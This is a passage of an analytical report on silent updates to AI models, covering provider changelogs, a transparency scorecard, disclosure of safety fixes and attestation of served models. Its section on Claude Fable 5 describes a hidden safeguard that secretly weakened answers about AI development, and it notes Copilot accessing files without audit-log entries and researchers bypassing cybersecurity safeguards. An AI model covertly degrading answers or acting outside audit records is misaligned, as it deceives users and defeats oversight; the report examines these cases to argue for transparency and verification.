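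Some of OpenAI's best entries describe faults. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, listed the affected products and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI did not say how large the effect was or when the bug began, though both models were only three days old.

### What the other providers record

Anthropic keeps separate logs for its API, its apps and Claude Code. Between 24 July and 3 September 2026, its API notes covered new models, retirements, prices, tools and programming libraries, often in great detail, but recorded no changes in the behaviour of existing models. One reason is that Anthropic promises not to alter the weights behind a model ID, which leaves less to report. However, Anthropic announced its August change to Claude Fable 5's biology classifier in a separate post, so a developer who followed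 only the API notes would have missed it.

Anthropic and xAI also publish system prompts. These are the most exact record of that one component, because readers can compare two versions word by word. Readers still have to work out what effect a change has, as Anthropic had to with the length limit in Claude Code's prompt.

Google's changelog for the Gemini API includes changes in who may use a model. In September 2026 Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before, but said the models were not deprecated. Researchers who had never used them were shut out, much as if the models had been retired. Google Cloud has a separate log for enterprise customers, the *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, which covers new features, bug fixes, known issues and deprecated functions.

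Google's alias policy differs by service. Abraham and Bucknall note that on Google's cloud platform, the automatically updated alias points to the latest stable model. In the Gemini API, aliases such as gemini-flash-latest follow the newest preview, and Google promised two weeks' notice before updating them, according to C# Corner's *Google Releases Updated Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite Models*. OpenAI's notices about chat-latest report updates it has already made.

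DeepSeek's changelog records the successive models behind its long-lived ID deepseek-chat. For example, when DeepSeek-V2.5 combined the company's general and coding models, both deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder began pointing to the new model so that existing programs would keep working.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall compared providers more systematically in their Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026. It has 29 questions about version names, changelogs, differences between the chatbot and the API, model retirement, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. Most are yes-or-no questions worth one point, and the maximum score is 37.

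One rater scored nine providers using public documents and ordinary API access. The rater saved the source, access date and relevant passage for every score, producing more than 270 rows of evidence. Where a page had changed, Internet Archive copies showed its contents from up to a year earlier. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score and whether similar evidence had earned similar scores. This audit was useful, but the co-author did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would disagree.

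| Provider | Points | Maximum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 37 | 62.2% |
| Cohere | 22 | 35 | 62.9% |
| Anthropic | 20 | 37 | 54.1% |
| Google | 18 | 37 | 48.6% |
| xAI | 15 | 37 | 40.5% |
| Mistral | 15 | 37 | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek | 15 | 37 | 40.5% |
| AI21 | 12 | 35 | 34.3% |
| Meta | 8 | 37 | 21.6% |

The mean score was 16.4 points, or 44.4% of 37. OpenAI scored the most points, but Cohere had the highest percentage because the two questions about chatbots did not apply to Cohere or AI21. Cohere also forbids customers from using its service for benchmarking, so outsiders are not free to check it.

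The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals:

| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in its model names | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Documents an exact version that customers can select | 5 of 9 |
| Describes changes in the behaviour of particular versions | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
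| Flags changes that affect safety | 2 of 9 |
| Offers a changelog that programs can read | 2 of 9 |
| Includes chatbot updates in the developers' changelog | 1 of 7 |
| Names the snapshot behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |

The "3 or 4" comes from a contradiction in the paper. Abraham and Bucknall write that four of the nine providers document behaviour changes, but the score in brackets beside it is three of nine. On either figure, most providers announce new models and prices much more reliably than they describe changes to models already in use. Abraham and Bucknall credit only Mistral with including chatbot updates. OpenAI could dispute that, since its API changelog records when chat-latest moves to a newer ChatGPT model.

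The totals depend a good deal on how providers retire models. Three questions cover the length of notice or support periods in days, and each is worth up to three points. Together with three yes-or-no questions about retirement, they account for 12 of the 37 points, while the five questions about changelogs account for 5. A company could therefore score fairly well by giving long notice and support periods when it retires models, even if it seldom explained how a current model had changed.

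A provider also earns the point for keeping a changelog, no matter how many updates the changelog omits. Abraham and Bucknall suggest that future work could measure the share of deployed versions that have no entry. For instance, ChatGPT's everyday model changed in May, June and August 2026, but OpenAI recorded only the May update in its Model Release Notes. It recorded the other two in its ChatGPT release notes.

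The Scorecard measures disclosure, and Abraham and Bucknall warn against reading a low score as evidence of misconduct. A company that never changes its models but publishes little would score badly. Meta's low score partly reflects limited access, since its hosted API was in preview or behind a waiting list during part of the study.

Abraham and Bucknall asked four different questions about seven companies that host other developers' models. Six of them, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google's cloud services, scored 3 out of 4, and Fireworks AI scored 2. Together AI was the only host to state the numerical precision at which it runs each model, so the other five companies that scored 3 must have lost their point on that question, and Together AI must have lost its point on another.

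The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, rates major developers on a much broader set of disclosures. According to Abraham and Bucknall, it found disclosure after release to be one of the weakest areas across providers, which fits their own results. The two findings are not fully independent, though, because Abraham and Bucknall drew some of their questions from the Index. Their Scorecard also covers hosting companies and examines updates more closely.

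### Why behaviour is harder to describe than code

Programmers have standard ways to announce changes. Many use semantic versioning, in which a version has three numbers, such as 2.4.1. They raise the third number for a bug fix, the second for a new feature that leaves existing programs working, and the first for a breaking change, which may stop existing programs from working. Release notes describe what changed between versions, and a deprecation notice gives users time to stop relying on a feature before it is removed.

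AI companies follow these habits for their own code. In August 2026 Anthropic released version 1.0 of its Python library with a guide that shows the code before and after every change, so developers can search their own code for the affected lines. For example, in programs that use Claude through Amazon's cloud, the library now reports an error if the developer has not chosen a region, instead of picking one by default. Anthropic also let customers who had built software around a test version of its file service keep receiving the old response format after it changed. Deprecation notices can be just as clear. In the same month OpenAI gave six months' notice that four speech transcription models would shut down on 26 February 2027, and named their replacements.

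Semantic versioning is much harder to apply to a model's behaviour, because nobody can list what an update will break. Removing a function from a library breaks only the programs that call it. New weights slightly alter the probabilities behind nearly every answer, and whether that breaks anything depends on how each customer uses the answers. Most readers may welcome fewer bullet points, but a program that splits each answer at the bullets could stop working. A provider that applied semantic versioning strictly might have to call every update a breaking change, and customers could not tell from the version number which updates were likely to break their software.

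The provider can't tell the effect of a change by inspecting the weights, so it has to run the old and new versions on many prompts and compare the answers. This is manageable when the task has a correct answer. When OpenAI replaced its dictation model in June 2026, it could report a word error rate at least 10% lower for the top languages it had tested. Changes in conversation are harder to measure because there is no correct answer to compare with.

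An average score can also hide losses on some kinds of input. *Model changelists* (2024), by Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues, proposes that release notes for commercial prediction services list the kinds of input on which an update does better or worse, instead of giving a single overall score. These kinds of input are difficult to find because usually nobody has labelled them in advance.

The August update to GPT-5.6 Sol shows why a provider may have to report results separately for each type of test. In OpenAI's standard self-harm test, which scores only the last reply in a fixed dialogue, the new version scored 93.4%, about the same as its predecessor's 93.7%. Performance declined only in the long simulated conversations. OpenAI also warns readers not to compare scores across system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time.

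### An example entry

A change to one component is easier to describe than new weights, because the provider can directly test what the component does. The entry below concerns a safety classifier. The company, model and figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dates | 2 March 2026, 09:00 UTC: 5% of requests. 9 March 2026, 14:00 UTC: all requests |
| Products | Chat app and API. Other companies' clouds will follow on 16 March |
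| Model ID | example-3 (unchanged) |
| Layer | Chemistry safety classifier, version 4 to version 5. We did not change the weights, system prompt or sampling settings |
| Reason | Version 4 blocked many harmless questions about pesticides and cleaning products |
| Measured effect | Harmless questions in English: blocked 180 of 2,000 before and 50 after. Dangerous requests: blocked 970 of 1,000 before and 962 after (20 newly allowed, 12 newly blocked) |
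| Known side effects | Harmless questions in Portuguese: blocked 15 of 500 before and 35 after |
| What users see | A notice whenever the classifier blocks a question, as before |
| Evaluations rerun | Refusal and jailbreak tests, through the public API, on 10 March. We did not rerun coding or mathematics tests |
| Advice | Rerun chemistry evaluations that include answers from before 9 March |
| Revisions to this entry | 12 March: added the Portuguese result and the reruns |

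The record has two dates because a customer could have reached either version of the classifier during the week between them. An evaluator should be suspicious of chemistry results from that week. Someone who has noticed a difference in poetry or arithmetic can see from the list of unchanged components that they should look for another cause.

Counts let readers judge the result for themselves. The new classifier treated 32 of the dangerous requests differently from the old one, and 20 of those were requests that the old one caught and the new one missed. If the two versions were equally good at catching such requests, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. This is therefore weak evidence that protection got worse, although a test of this size could miss a small decline. The result is clearer in Portuguese, where the share of harmless questions blocked rose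 from 3% to 7%. In English it fell from 9% to 2.5%, and a single average over both languages would have shown only an improvement.

### What fuller records would cost

A complete record would be long, so labels that let readers filter it would help. On 29 September 2026 alone, OpenAI posted 16 entries in its ChatGPT release notes. One announced a new model, and most of the others concerned plans, plugins and other features. If every edit to a prompt or classifier also had its own entry, few people would read them all. OpenAI's combined release notes already label each entry with the product and the stage of release, but not the layer. Google Cloud lets customers search its release notes with code, through its BigQuery database service. An evaluator who could filter entries by model ID and layer would have little need to read the rest.

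Measuring a change's effect takes more work than writing the entry. A provider has usually tested a major update before release, so it already has most of the numbers. It may have no numbers for a small repair, in which case it can write that it has not measured the effect. That statement is more useful to an evaluator than a claim that the model has improved.

Staged tests are harder to disclose in advance, because providers try many changes on a small share of users and abandon some of them, and announcing a test could influence the reactions it is supposed to measure. A provider could instead publish an entry when the test ends, with its dates and the share of users it reached. Evaluators could then at least explain odd answers from that period, which they can't do for OpenAI's 2025 test of safety routing in ChatGPT.

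Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and describing exactly which dangerous requests a new classifier lets through would help people misuse the model. The example entry omits the classifier's rules and the test questions. Some technical details are evidently less sensitive. Abraham and Bucknall report that Together AI states that it serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit number format called MXFP4, while its competitor Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the precision.

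Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist precise disclosure rules, which would raise their costs and expose them to more scrutiny from auditors. A provider that admits a decline in an entry also gives critics something to quote. OpenAI still published the self-harm result for GPT-5.6 Sol on the day it released the update.

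## Deciding whether a fix may be made quietly

OpenAI could publish a bad self-harm result for GPT-5.6 Sol without helping anyone misuse the model. But if a provider learns that people can trick its model into helping with a cyberattack, an exact account of the fix might show others what to try next. The provider then has to decide how much to say, to whom and when, and it has options other than silence.

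### Reasons to keep quiet

The best argument for silence is that notices help attackers. Someone who is told that their request was blocked learns roughly where the boundary lies and can try again. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his review of Fable 5's system card, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), compares such notices to an oracle. To compensate, the provider has to block a wider range of requests, including many harmless ones. Anthropic calls the extra range a safety margin, and for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. If attackers get no feedback, the provider can block a narrower range, and fewer innocent people get a worse answer.

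This argument applies to notices on individual answers, but it is much weaker against a dated public entry, which gives no feedback on anyone's attempts. When Anthropic announced the August 2026 change to Fable 5's biology classifier, it gave the measured effect, examples of health questions that Fable 5 would now answer, and three subjects that would still be diverted: virology, toxicology and molecular design. It did not publish the classifier's rules. If a company can say this much about a safeguard against biological weapons, it can probably say something about most other safeguards.

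Urgency is another reason to make a fix quietly, but it only justifies a late notice, because the company can write one an hour or a week after the repair. When OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night in April 2025, users would have gained nothing from waiting for someone to draft a notice. Anthropic promises to start deploying a first defence against the most severe jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

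Finally, trivial notices can make important ones hard to find. In February 2024 the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, began assigning their own bugs CVEs, which are numbered entries in a public catalogue of known security flaws. Almost any kernel bug might affect security somewhere, so they have issued thousands, and administrators struggle to pick out the few that matter to them. Labelling the entries would help, as it would in a long changelog. Leaving some out would help only if the developers could tell which ones nobody needs, which they often can't do.

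### What silence costs other people

A fix changes only future answers. Google stopped showing summaries for some searches about liver tests, but people who had already read the wrong ranges received no correction. A quiet fix can also make the damage harder to discover, because anyone who checks later will find the system working.

Researchers may also misread their results. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic offers only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. It also discloses a likely reason for the gap, which is that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safeguard and the older Claude Opus 4.8 finished the task. If the safeguards had instead weakened Fable 5's answers undetectably, an outside tester could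 easily have concluded that Fable 5 was worse at coding.

A provider that fixes a fault in secret is the only judge of whether the fault mattered and whether the fix worked. Anthropic's own tests missed the harm from the length limit in Claude Code for weeks. Outsiders can check a fix without anyone publishing a dangerous technique. After Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. CAISI's researchers found them extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic's summary of their findings.

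### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. The passage about secretly weakening answers on frontier model development was on page 13 of the system card. Its examples of such development were work on pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design.

Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up AI development, and in particular about helping other developers build powerful systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe the risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but that does little to stop people willing to break the terms. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic later clarified that it was mainly thinking of foreign adversaries.

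When a safeguard on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation was triggered, Fable 5 handed the request to Opus 4.8 and told the user. Only the safeguard on AI development was hidden. According to the passage that Willison reproduced, Anthropic expected it to affect 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations might have been larger than these averages suggest. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and these sent a typical amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1) would have received a weakened answer. If they sent ten times the typical amount, the share would still be 3%.

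The objections began within hours. Some people objected to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him is "categorically misaligned AI". He wrote that he could no longer trust Fable 5 in his own field, and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it had for biology. Other critics worried that academics would be unable to benchmark the model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told his followers that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour.

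Others objected to the restriction itself, whether or not it was visible. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who complained that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, pointed out that medical research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease may also have an AI component.

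Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday, the day after the release, telling Maxwell Zeff of WIRED that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologising. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the statement and the longer explanation that followed. Anthropic said that visible safeguards take time to build because users can probe them, so they have to be robust. It said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly, which had allowed it to release the model quickly with very few false positives.

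Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning but still thinks the decision was a serious mistake. He argues that even if the hidden safeguard affects only 0.03% of requests, people might worry about 3% of theirs and suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looks odd. That would be far worse, in his view, than openly switching models in 0.3% of cases, since those users would still get Opus 4.8. His 3% and 0.3% figures are illustrative. But many people on X were already insisting that the true rate must be higher than 0.03%, and Anthropic had given them no way to check, so the safeguard's narrow scope could not reassure them.

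He also points out, in Anthropic's favour, that every AI company trains its models to hold back on some subjects, and that users cannot see that either. I think the two practices differ because companies often do not know exactly what their training has suppressed, whereas Anthropic's system would have detected a particular request and then weakened the answer, and could have told the user at that moment.

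Under the new arrangement, a flagged request in Claude's apps goes to Opus 4.8 with a notice. The API blocks a flagged request by default and returns a reason with a category, which developers can log. Developers can also have another model answer automatically, and the response then records the switch. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users on 12 June because of US export controls, so few people can have encountered the new safeguard before the model returned on 1 July.

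Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible might mean more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Fable 5's other visible safeguards were already far too broad. When Understanding AI's reporter asked "What is protein?" on the Wednesday, the system switched to the weaker model. But he could see the mistake and write about it, and the system soon answered the question normally. If the safeguard had been hidden, he might have received a poor explanation and blamed the model.

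The visible safeguards have since become more precise. The biology classifier improved in August, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports fewer false positives from the cybersecurity classifiers than Fable 5 had at launch. This fits Anthropic's claim that good visible safeguards take time. It also suggests that the hidden safeguard mainly made an earlier release possible.

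Anthropic corrected the record quickly but removed the old text. The changelog in the revised system card of 11 June records the replacement, but the section on safeguards now describes only the new version. The original wording survives in quotations by Willison and Lambert. The revised card keeps one detail about the first version, that early prototypes had caused repeated failures in Claude's reasoning. In a note added to his article, Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

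### How software security handles the same choice

Security researchers have argued about quiet fixes for decades, and most now follow some form of coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately, the company fixes it, and the details become public afterwards. A deadline keeps the company from delaying indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days. If a company releases a fix in that time, the team usually withholds the technical details for another 30 days so that users can install the fix. In July 2025 the team began a trial in which, about a week after reporting a flaw, it also announces the company and product affected and the date the deadline expires.

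Coordinated disclosure doesn't settle how a company should treat flaws that it finds or fixes by itself. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote in 2008 that he considered security bugs normal bugs and saw no reason to announce them specially. His critics replied that administrators need to know which updates are urgent. Silence also protects customers less than it seems to when they install the software themselves, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what the patch fixed. Anthropic makes the same point when explaining why Fable 5 may not generate attack code automatically, noting that attackers can sometimes build such code from a public report or from the patch.

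With a hosted system, outsiders have no patch to analyze, so a quiet fix reveals less about the flaw. Customers also have nothing to install, which removes the usual reason to announce a fix. For years, cloud companies generally issued no CVE when customers did not have to act.

In June 2022, Amit Yoran, then the head of the security company Tenable, accused Microsoft of silently patching one of two flaws that Tenable had reported in the Azure Synapse service, and of playing down the risk. He argued that customers who aren't told about a flaw cannot know whether they were vulnerable, or whether someone attacked them before the fix. Even after a patch is installed, customers may want to look for stolen data, change passwords or warn their own clients.

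Microsoft moved partway towards this view in June 2024, when its Security Response Center announced in *Toward greater transparency* that it would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers had nothing to install or change. The promise covered only critical flaws, and that limit soon mattered for two flaws in Microsoft's AI assistant.

### Two flaws in Microsoft Copilot

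Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have exposed a company's internal data. It named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and in June published a critical-rated vulnerability entry, CVE-2025-32711, stating that customers did not need to do anything. Aim Security published its own account at the same time. Microsoft said no customers had been affected. Anyone can still look up the entry, and a company that used Copilot during those months knows which period to ask about.

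The other flaw concerned the audit log, a company's record of who has opened which files. Copilot could sometimes use a file without leaving an entry in the log. Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio reported this in July 2025, and Microsoft released a fix in August. In *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* (2025), he writes that Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one step below critical, declined to issue a CVE and had no plans to inform customers. He also reports that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had told Microsoft about the problem a year earlier.

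As far as Korman's account shows, Microsoft followed its stated policy in both cases. The policy fits the audit-log flaw badly. Severity ratings mostly measure what an attacker could do, and by that standard EchoLeak was plainly worse. But customers had more use for a notice about the audit-log flaw, because it left lasting gaps in their own records that the August fix did not fill. Hospitals, banks and courts may rely on those records years later to establish whether someone read a file.

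The same goes for many faults in AI systems. Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 gave attackers nothing to exploit, so a security team might have ranked it very low, but a researcher who had collected Claude's answers that month still needed to know about it.

### Reporting flaws in AI systems

CVEs also leave out most of what goes wrong with an AI model. A sycophantic answer or a wrong range for a liver test is not a security vulnerability in the usual sense, and the person who notices it may have nobody to tell. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argue that reporting for general-purpose AI lags far behind software security. They make three proposals:

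- Researchers should use a standard form for reporting flaws, with details such as the version of the system and the time of the fault, and should follow agreed rules for testing.
- Providers should accept reports on a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith.
- Shared infrastructure should pass a report to everyone it may concern, because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models.

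Silent updates hinder the first proposal. Suppose someone reports a harmful answer on Monday and the provider changes a classifier on Tuesday without saying so. On Wednesday the staff who read the report can't reproduce the fault, and may close the case as a mistaken report. Without a dated entry recording the change, the reporter can't tell whether the provider repaired the fault or the model happened to answer differently.

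The third proposal makes secrecy harder to defend. A provider that quietly repairs its own model leaves its competitors' users exposed to the same technique. It can avoid this by warning the other companies in confidence.

Since Longpre and colleagues wrote, Anthropic has opened a channel for reporting possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. It has also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a five-level severity scale, which it describes as an early draft. A jailbreak's score depends on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily they could find it.

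One of its examples is Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have scored high, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can detect Log4Shell. A detail that is dangerous now may be harmless in a year, so a provider with a good reason to withhold it should set a date to reconsider.

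The scale is less useful for deciding what to tell users. A technique scores lower if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, which is reasonable for a measure of attack risk, but the scale doesn't measure how many people relied on a faulty answer. It also covers only cybersecurity, so Anthropic would need another measure for problems such as a classifier that wrongly withheld medical information.

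### Between silence and full disclosure

A provider can disclose part of what it knows, or tell only some people. The options protect different groups.

| Option | Whom it helps | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Notice without detail: a change happened in this product on this date | Evaluators, who can separate older results from newer ones | Users cannot judge whether the change affected them |
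| Delayed detail: a full account once the repair is in place | Researchers and customers who need to review past work | People who rely on the system during the delay |
| Confidential notice to a regulator | The public, indirectly, if the regulator tests the repair | Users, who learn nothing and cannot correct their work |
| Aggregate report: how often a safeguard acted in a given period | Anyone watching whether a practice is growing | Users, who cannot tell which answers it altered |
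| Visible flag on each affected answer | The user, and evaluators who save the flag with the answer | The safeguard itself, which attackers can probe |

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced, without giving details, that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This was a discovery rather than a change to a product, but it posed a similar dilemma. The companies said in a joint statement that they had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that they will not publish their methods. The notice was still useful because organisations could respond by moving to newer encryption standards that do not share the weaknesses.

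A vague notice can also do harm, because people who know that something is wrong, but not what, may imagine something worse. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. A vague notice therefore works best when it includes advice that people can follow without knowing the details, such as "rerun chemistry tests from before 9 March", rather than only a general statement such as "we have improved our safeguards".

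For most security fixes, a company can reasonably wait before publishing the details. Anthropic's account of the Amazon jailbreak, published 18 days after the export controls took effect, described the kind of behaviour involved, how often the new classifier blocked it and the increase in false positives, but left out the prompts. Project Zero sets its deadline in advance because a company that can postpone publication indefinitely will usually find a reason to do so.

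Notifying officials confidentially is useful when even a general public description would help attackers. In June 2026 Anthropic promised to tell the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. Some laws also require incident reports to officials. But a regulator can only check what it has the staff and access to test, and telling the regulator does not help a doctor who followed an AI's wrong answer.

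Aggregate figures are easy to publish and reveal little about where a boundary lies. Anthropic's 0.03% was such a figure, but it was a forecast. Monthly counts of what the safeguard actually did would have been better, especially if an outside auditor had checked them and they had shown how unevenly it affected different organisations.

When a provider has deliberately weakened an answer, a visible flag is hard to do without, because nobody else can tell the user in time. Such a flag gives attackers the most information, but the provider can limit what it reveals by naming only a broad category, as Anthropic now does on its API.

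Combining these options often removes the conflict. The provider can publish the date, the product and the measured effect, give the dangerous details to a regulator, and set a date for releasing the rest. Repairs to accidental faults in speed, routing or formatting rarely involve details that would help an attacker, so the security argument seldom applies to them. It also did not apply to the Copilot audit log once the fix was in place. Microsoft could have told its customers on 18 August 2025 that earlier logs might lack some of Copilot's file accesses. An attacker could no longer have used that information, and a company investigating a leak would have known that Copilot could have accessed a file without the log showing it.

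## Proving that the system served is the system tested

A regulator who receives a confidential safety report still has to know whether it describes the system people use, with its current weights, system prompt and classifiers. Abraham and Bucknall call a checkable link between the report and that system a "chain of custody", the term courts use for the record of who has handled a piece of evidence.

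Researchers examined the most recent safety evaluation from each of nine AI providers. They checked whether it identified one exact model, whether outsiders could still reach that model through the API, and whether it described the tests well enough for someone else to repeat them. No provider's evaluation met all three conditions. The providers do test their models, and seven of the nine published numerical safety results. Six compared the results of successive versions.

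### Tracing one GPT-5 result

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 is among the most detailed documents in the sample. Suppose an auditor wants to check one of its figures, such as the share of answers OpenAI rated "not unsafe" in some category of harmful requests.

1. The auditor looks up which model OpenAI tested. The card gives the names gpt-5-main, for the fast model, and gpt-5-thinking, for the reasoning model. Each is the name of a model family rather than of one fixed snapshot.
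2. The auditor looks for the same model in the API. OpenAI offers dated snapshots there, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't say which snapshot produced the figures, so the auditor has to guess.
3. The auditor sends test questions and checks the model name in each response. OpenAI's own software writes that name. It could stay the same if OpenAI had quantised the weights or replaced a classifier.
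4. The auditor looks for the content policy that applied to the tested model. OpenAI's usage policies cover its whole service and are not tied to a snapshot, so the auditor can't tell which revision was in force.

The chain breaks at the second step, which OpenAI could fix by printing the snapshot's ID in the card. The third step is harder to fix, because even with a more exact name, the auditor would have to trust the provider that the name is accurate. *NanoZK* (2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs, observes that only contracts now deter providers from quietly substituting a cheaper model. The auditor also has little time left, because OpenAI is about to retire gpt-5-2025-08-07.

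Anthropic came closest to showing that the model it serves is the model it tested. It said in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, which customers can select by ID. However, some of the scores for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but customers cannot call the model that such a score describes. They also cannot confirm that the API runs the snapshot named in the response.

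### Hashes, receipts and public logs

The easiest remedy is a content hash, the kind of code Replicate uses to label the versions it hosts. Changing a single bit of a file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. If a provider published the hash of the weights it tested, an inspector with access to its weight files could later check whether they were the same weights.

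Abraham and Bucknall write that an evaluator who records Replicate's hash can later verify that the served version is identical to the tested one. This claim is slightly too strong, because the evaluator sees the hash that Replicate reports but can't inspect the server's memory, and so must still trust Replicate to run the files that match that hash.

A hash also does not reveal what a secret file does. Imamura (2026) explains in *Attestable Audit* that outsiders can at most confirm that something with a given hash is running, and must rely on the developer for everything else.

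A provider can also sign its responses. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed records for existing APIs, which are easy to adopt because they don't change the format of requests or responses. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that such a record comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. It still has some value, because a provider that signs a false record cannot later deny having made the claim.

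A public release log makes it harder to give different people different software. The operator can add entries but can't alter or remove old ones without others noticing. Apple uses one for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes each production release in the log, and the phone sends data only to a server that can prove it is running a logged release. If Apple built a special version for one user, it would have to log that version too.

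*Is private inference real yet?*, a review of companies that offer private AI services, describes a similar arrangement at NEAR AI. The company records each change to its software configuration on a public blockchain. One compatible client program, Hermes, won't connect after a change until someone has reviewed and approved the new configuration. Hermes users therefore can't receive a silent update to the recorded software, but each change interrupts their service.

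### Attestation by secure hardware

The proof an iPhone requires is called an attestation. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. When the TEE starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the loaded software and signs it with a secret key. A customer can check the signature and compare the hash with a published one.

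Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used TEEs to design a chain of custody from the test to the answer:

1. The auditor loads encrypted test questions and test code into a TEE, and the provider loads its encrypted model. Neither can see what the other has loaded.
2. The TEE runs the test. It signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and the statement goes into a public log.
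3. To serve the public, the provider loads the model into another TEE, which compares the model's hash with the log and stops if they differ.
4. Each user receives, with the answer, a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit score.

An auditor tracing a GPT-5 result through such a system would not have to guess the snapshot or trust the model name.

The prototype was expensive because Amazon's TEEs ran on ordinary processors instead of GPUs, the chips that usually run AI models. Producing 100,000 tokens with a small Llama model cost $5.80 in the TEE, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the ratio for similar processors without a TEE, which cost $2.61. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in TEE support could reduce the overhead to about five times.

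Limited memory also forced them to test a quantised model. Their design includes a signed statement that this model came from the full-precision one, which is meant to let an audit of the quantised model stand in for an audit of the original. But the quantised model in the TEE answered 51.4% of MMLU questions correctly, while the full-precision model on a GPU answered 58.9%. The two runs also differed in context size, but a gap that large is a reason to audit the version the public will use.

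Customers must still trust the hardware manufacturer, and in this prototype Amazon both made the TEE and hosted it. They must also read the attested software or rely on someone who has. At RedPill, a company covered in *Is private inference real yet?*, the attestation was accurate, but as of 5 May 2026 the software it identified for every model in one group was development software that let the operator log in remotely.

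Attestation can cover more than weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes signed statements that include the system prompt and the result of a second model's check of the answer. A router could also run inside a TEE. But the more a provider includes, the more often the hash changes and the old audit stops applying. If Anthropic had included Claude Fable 5's biology classifier, the classifier's repair in August 2026 would have required a new audit. A provider can rerun automated tests for every release, but it can hardly repeat weeks of expert review each time.

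Imamura's design runs automatic checks on secret files inside a TEE and attests the results. His prototype ran a security scanner on Python code, and he notes that the same method could apply to a model's weights. He also warns that a developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so he advises customers to specify which audits they require.

The main obstacle now is that the largest AI services don't offer attestation to customers. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google and Amazon sell the underlying secure computing but don't make it available for requests to their AI services, Gemini and Bedrock, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such option. The paper estimates that companies could comply within two or three years if a regulator required attestation.

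### TOPLOC: checking an answer by recomputing it

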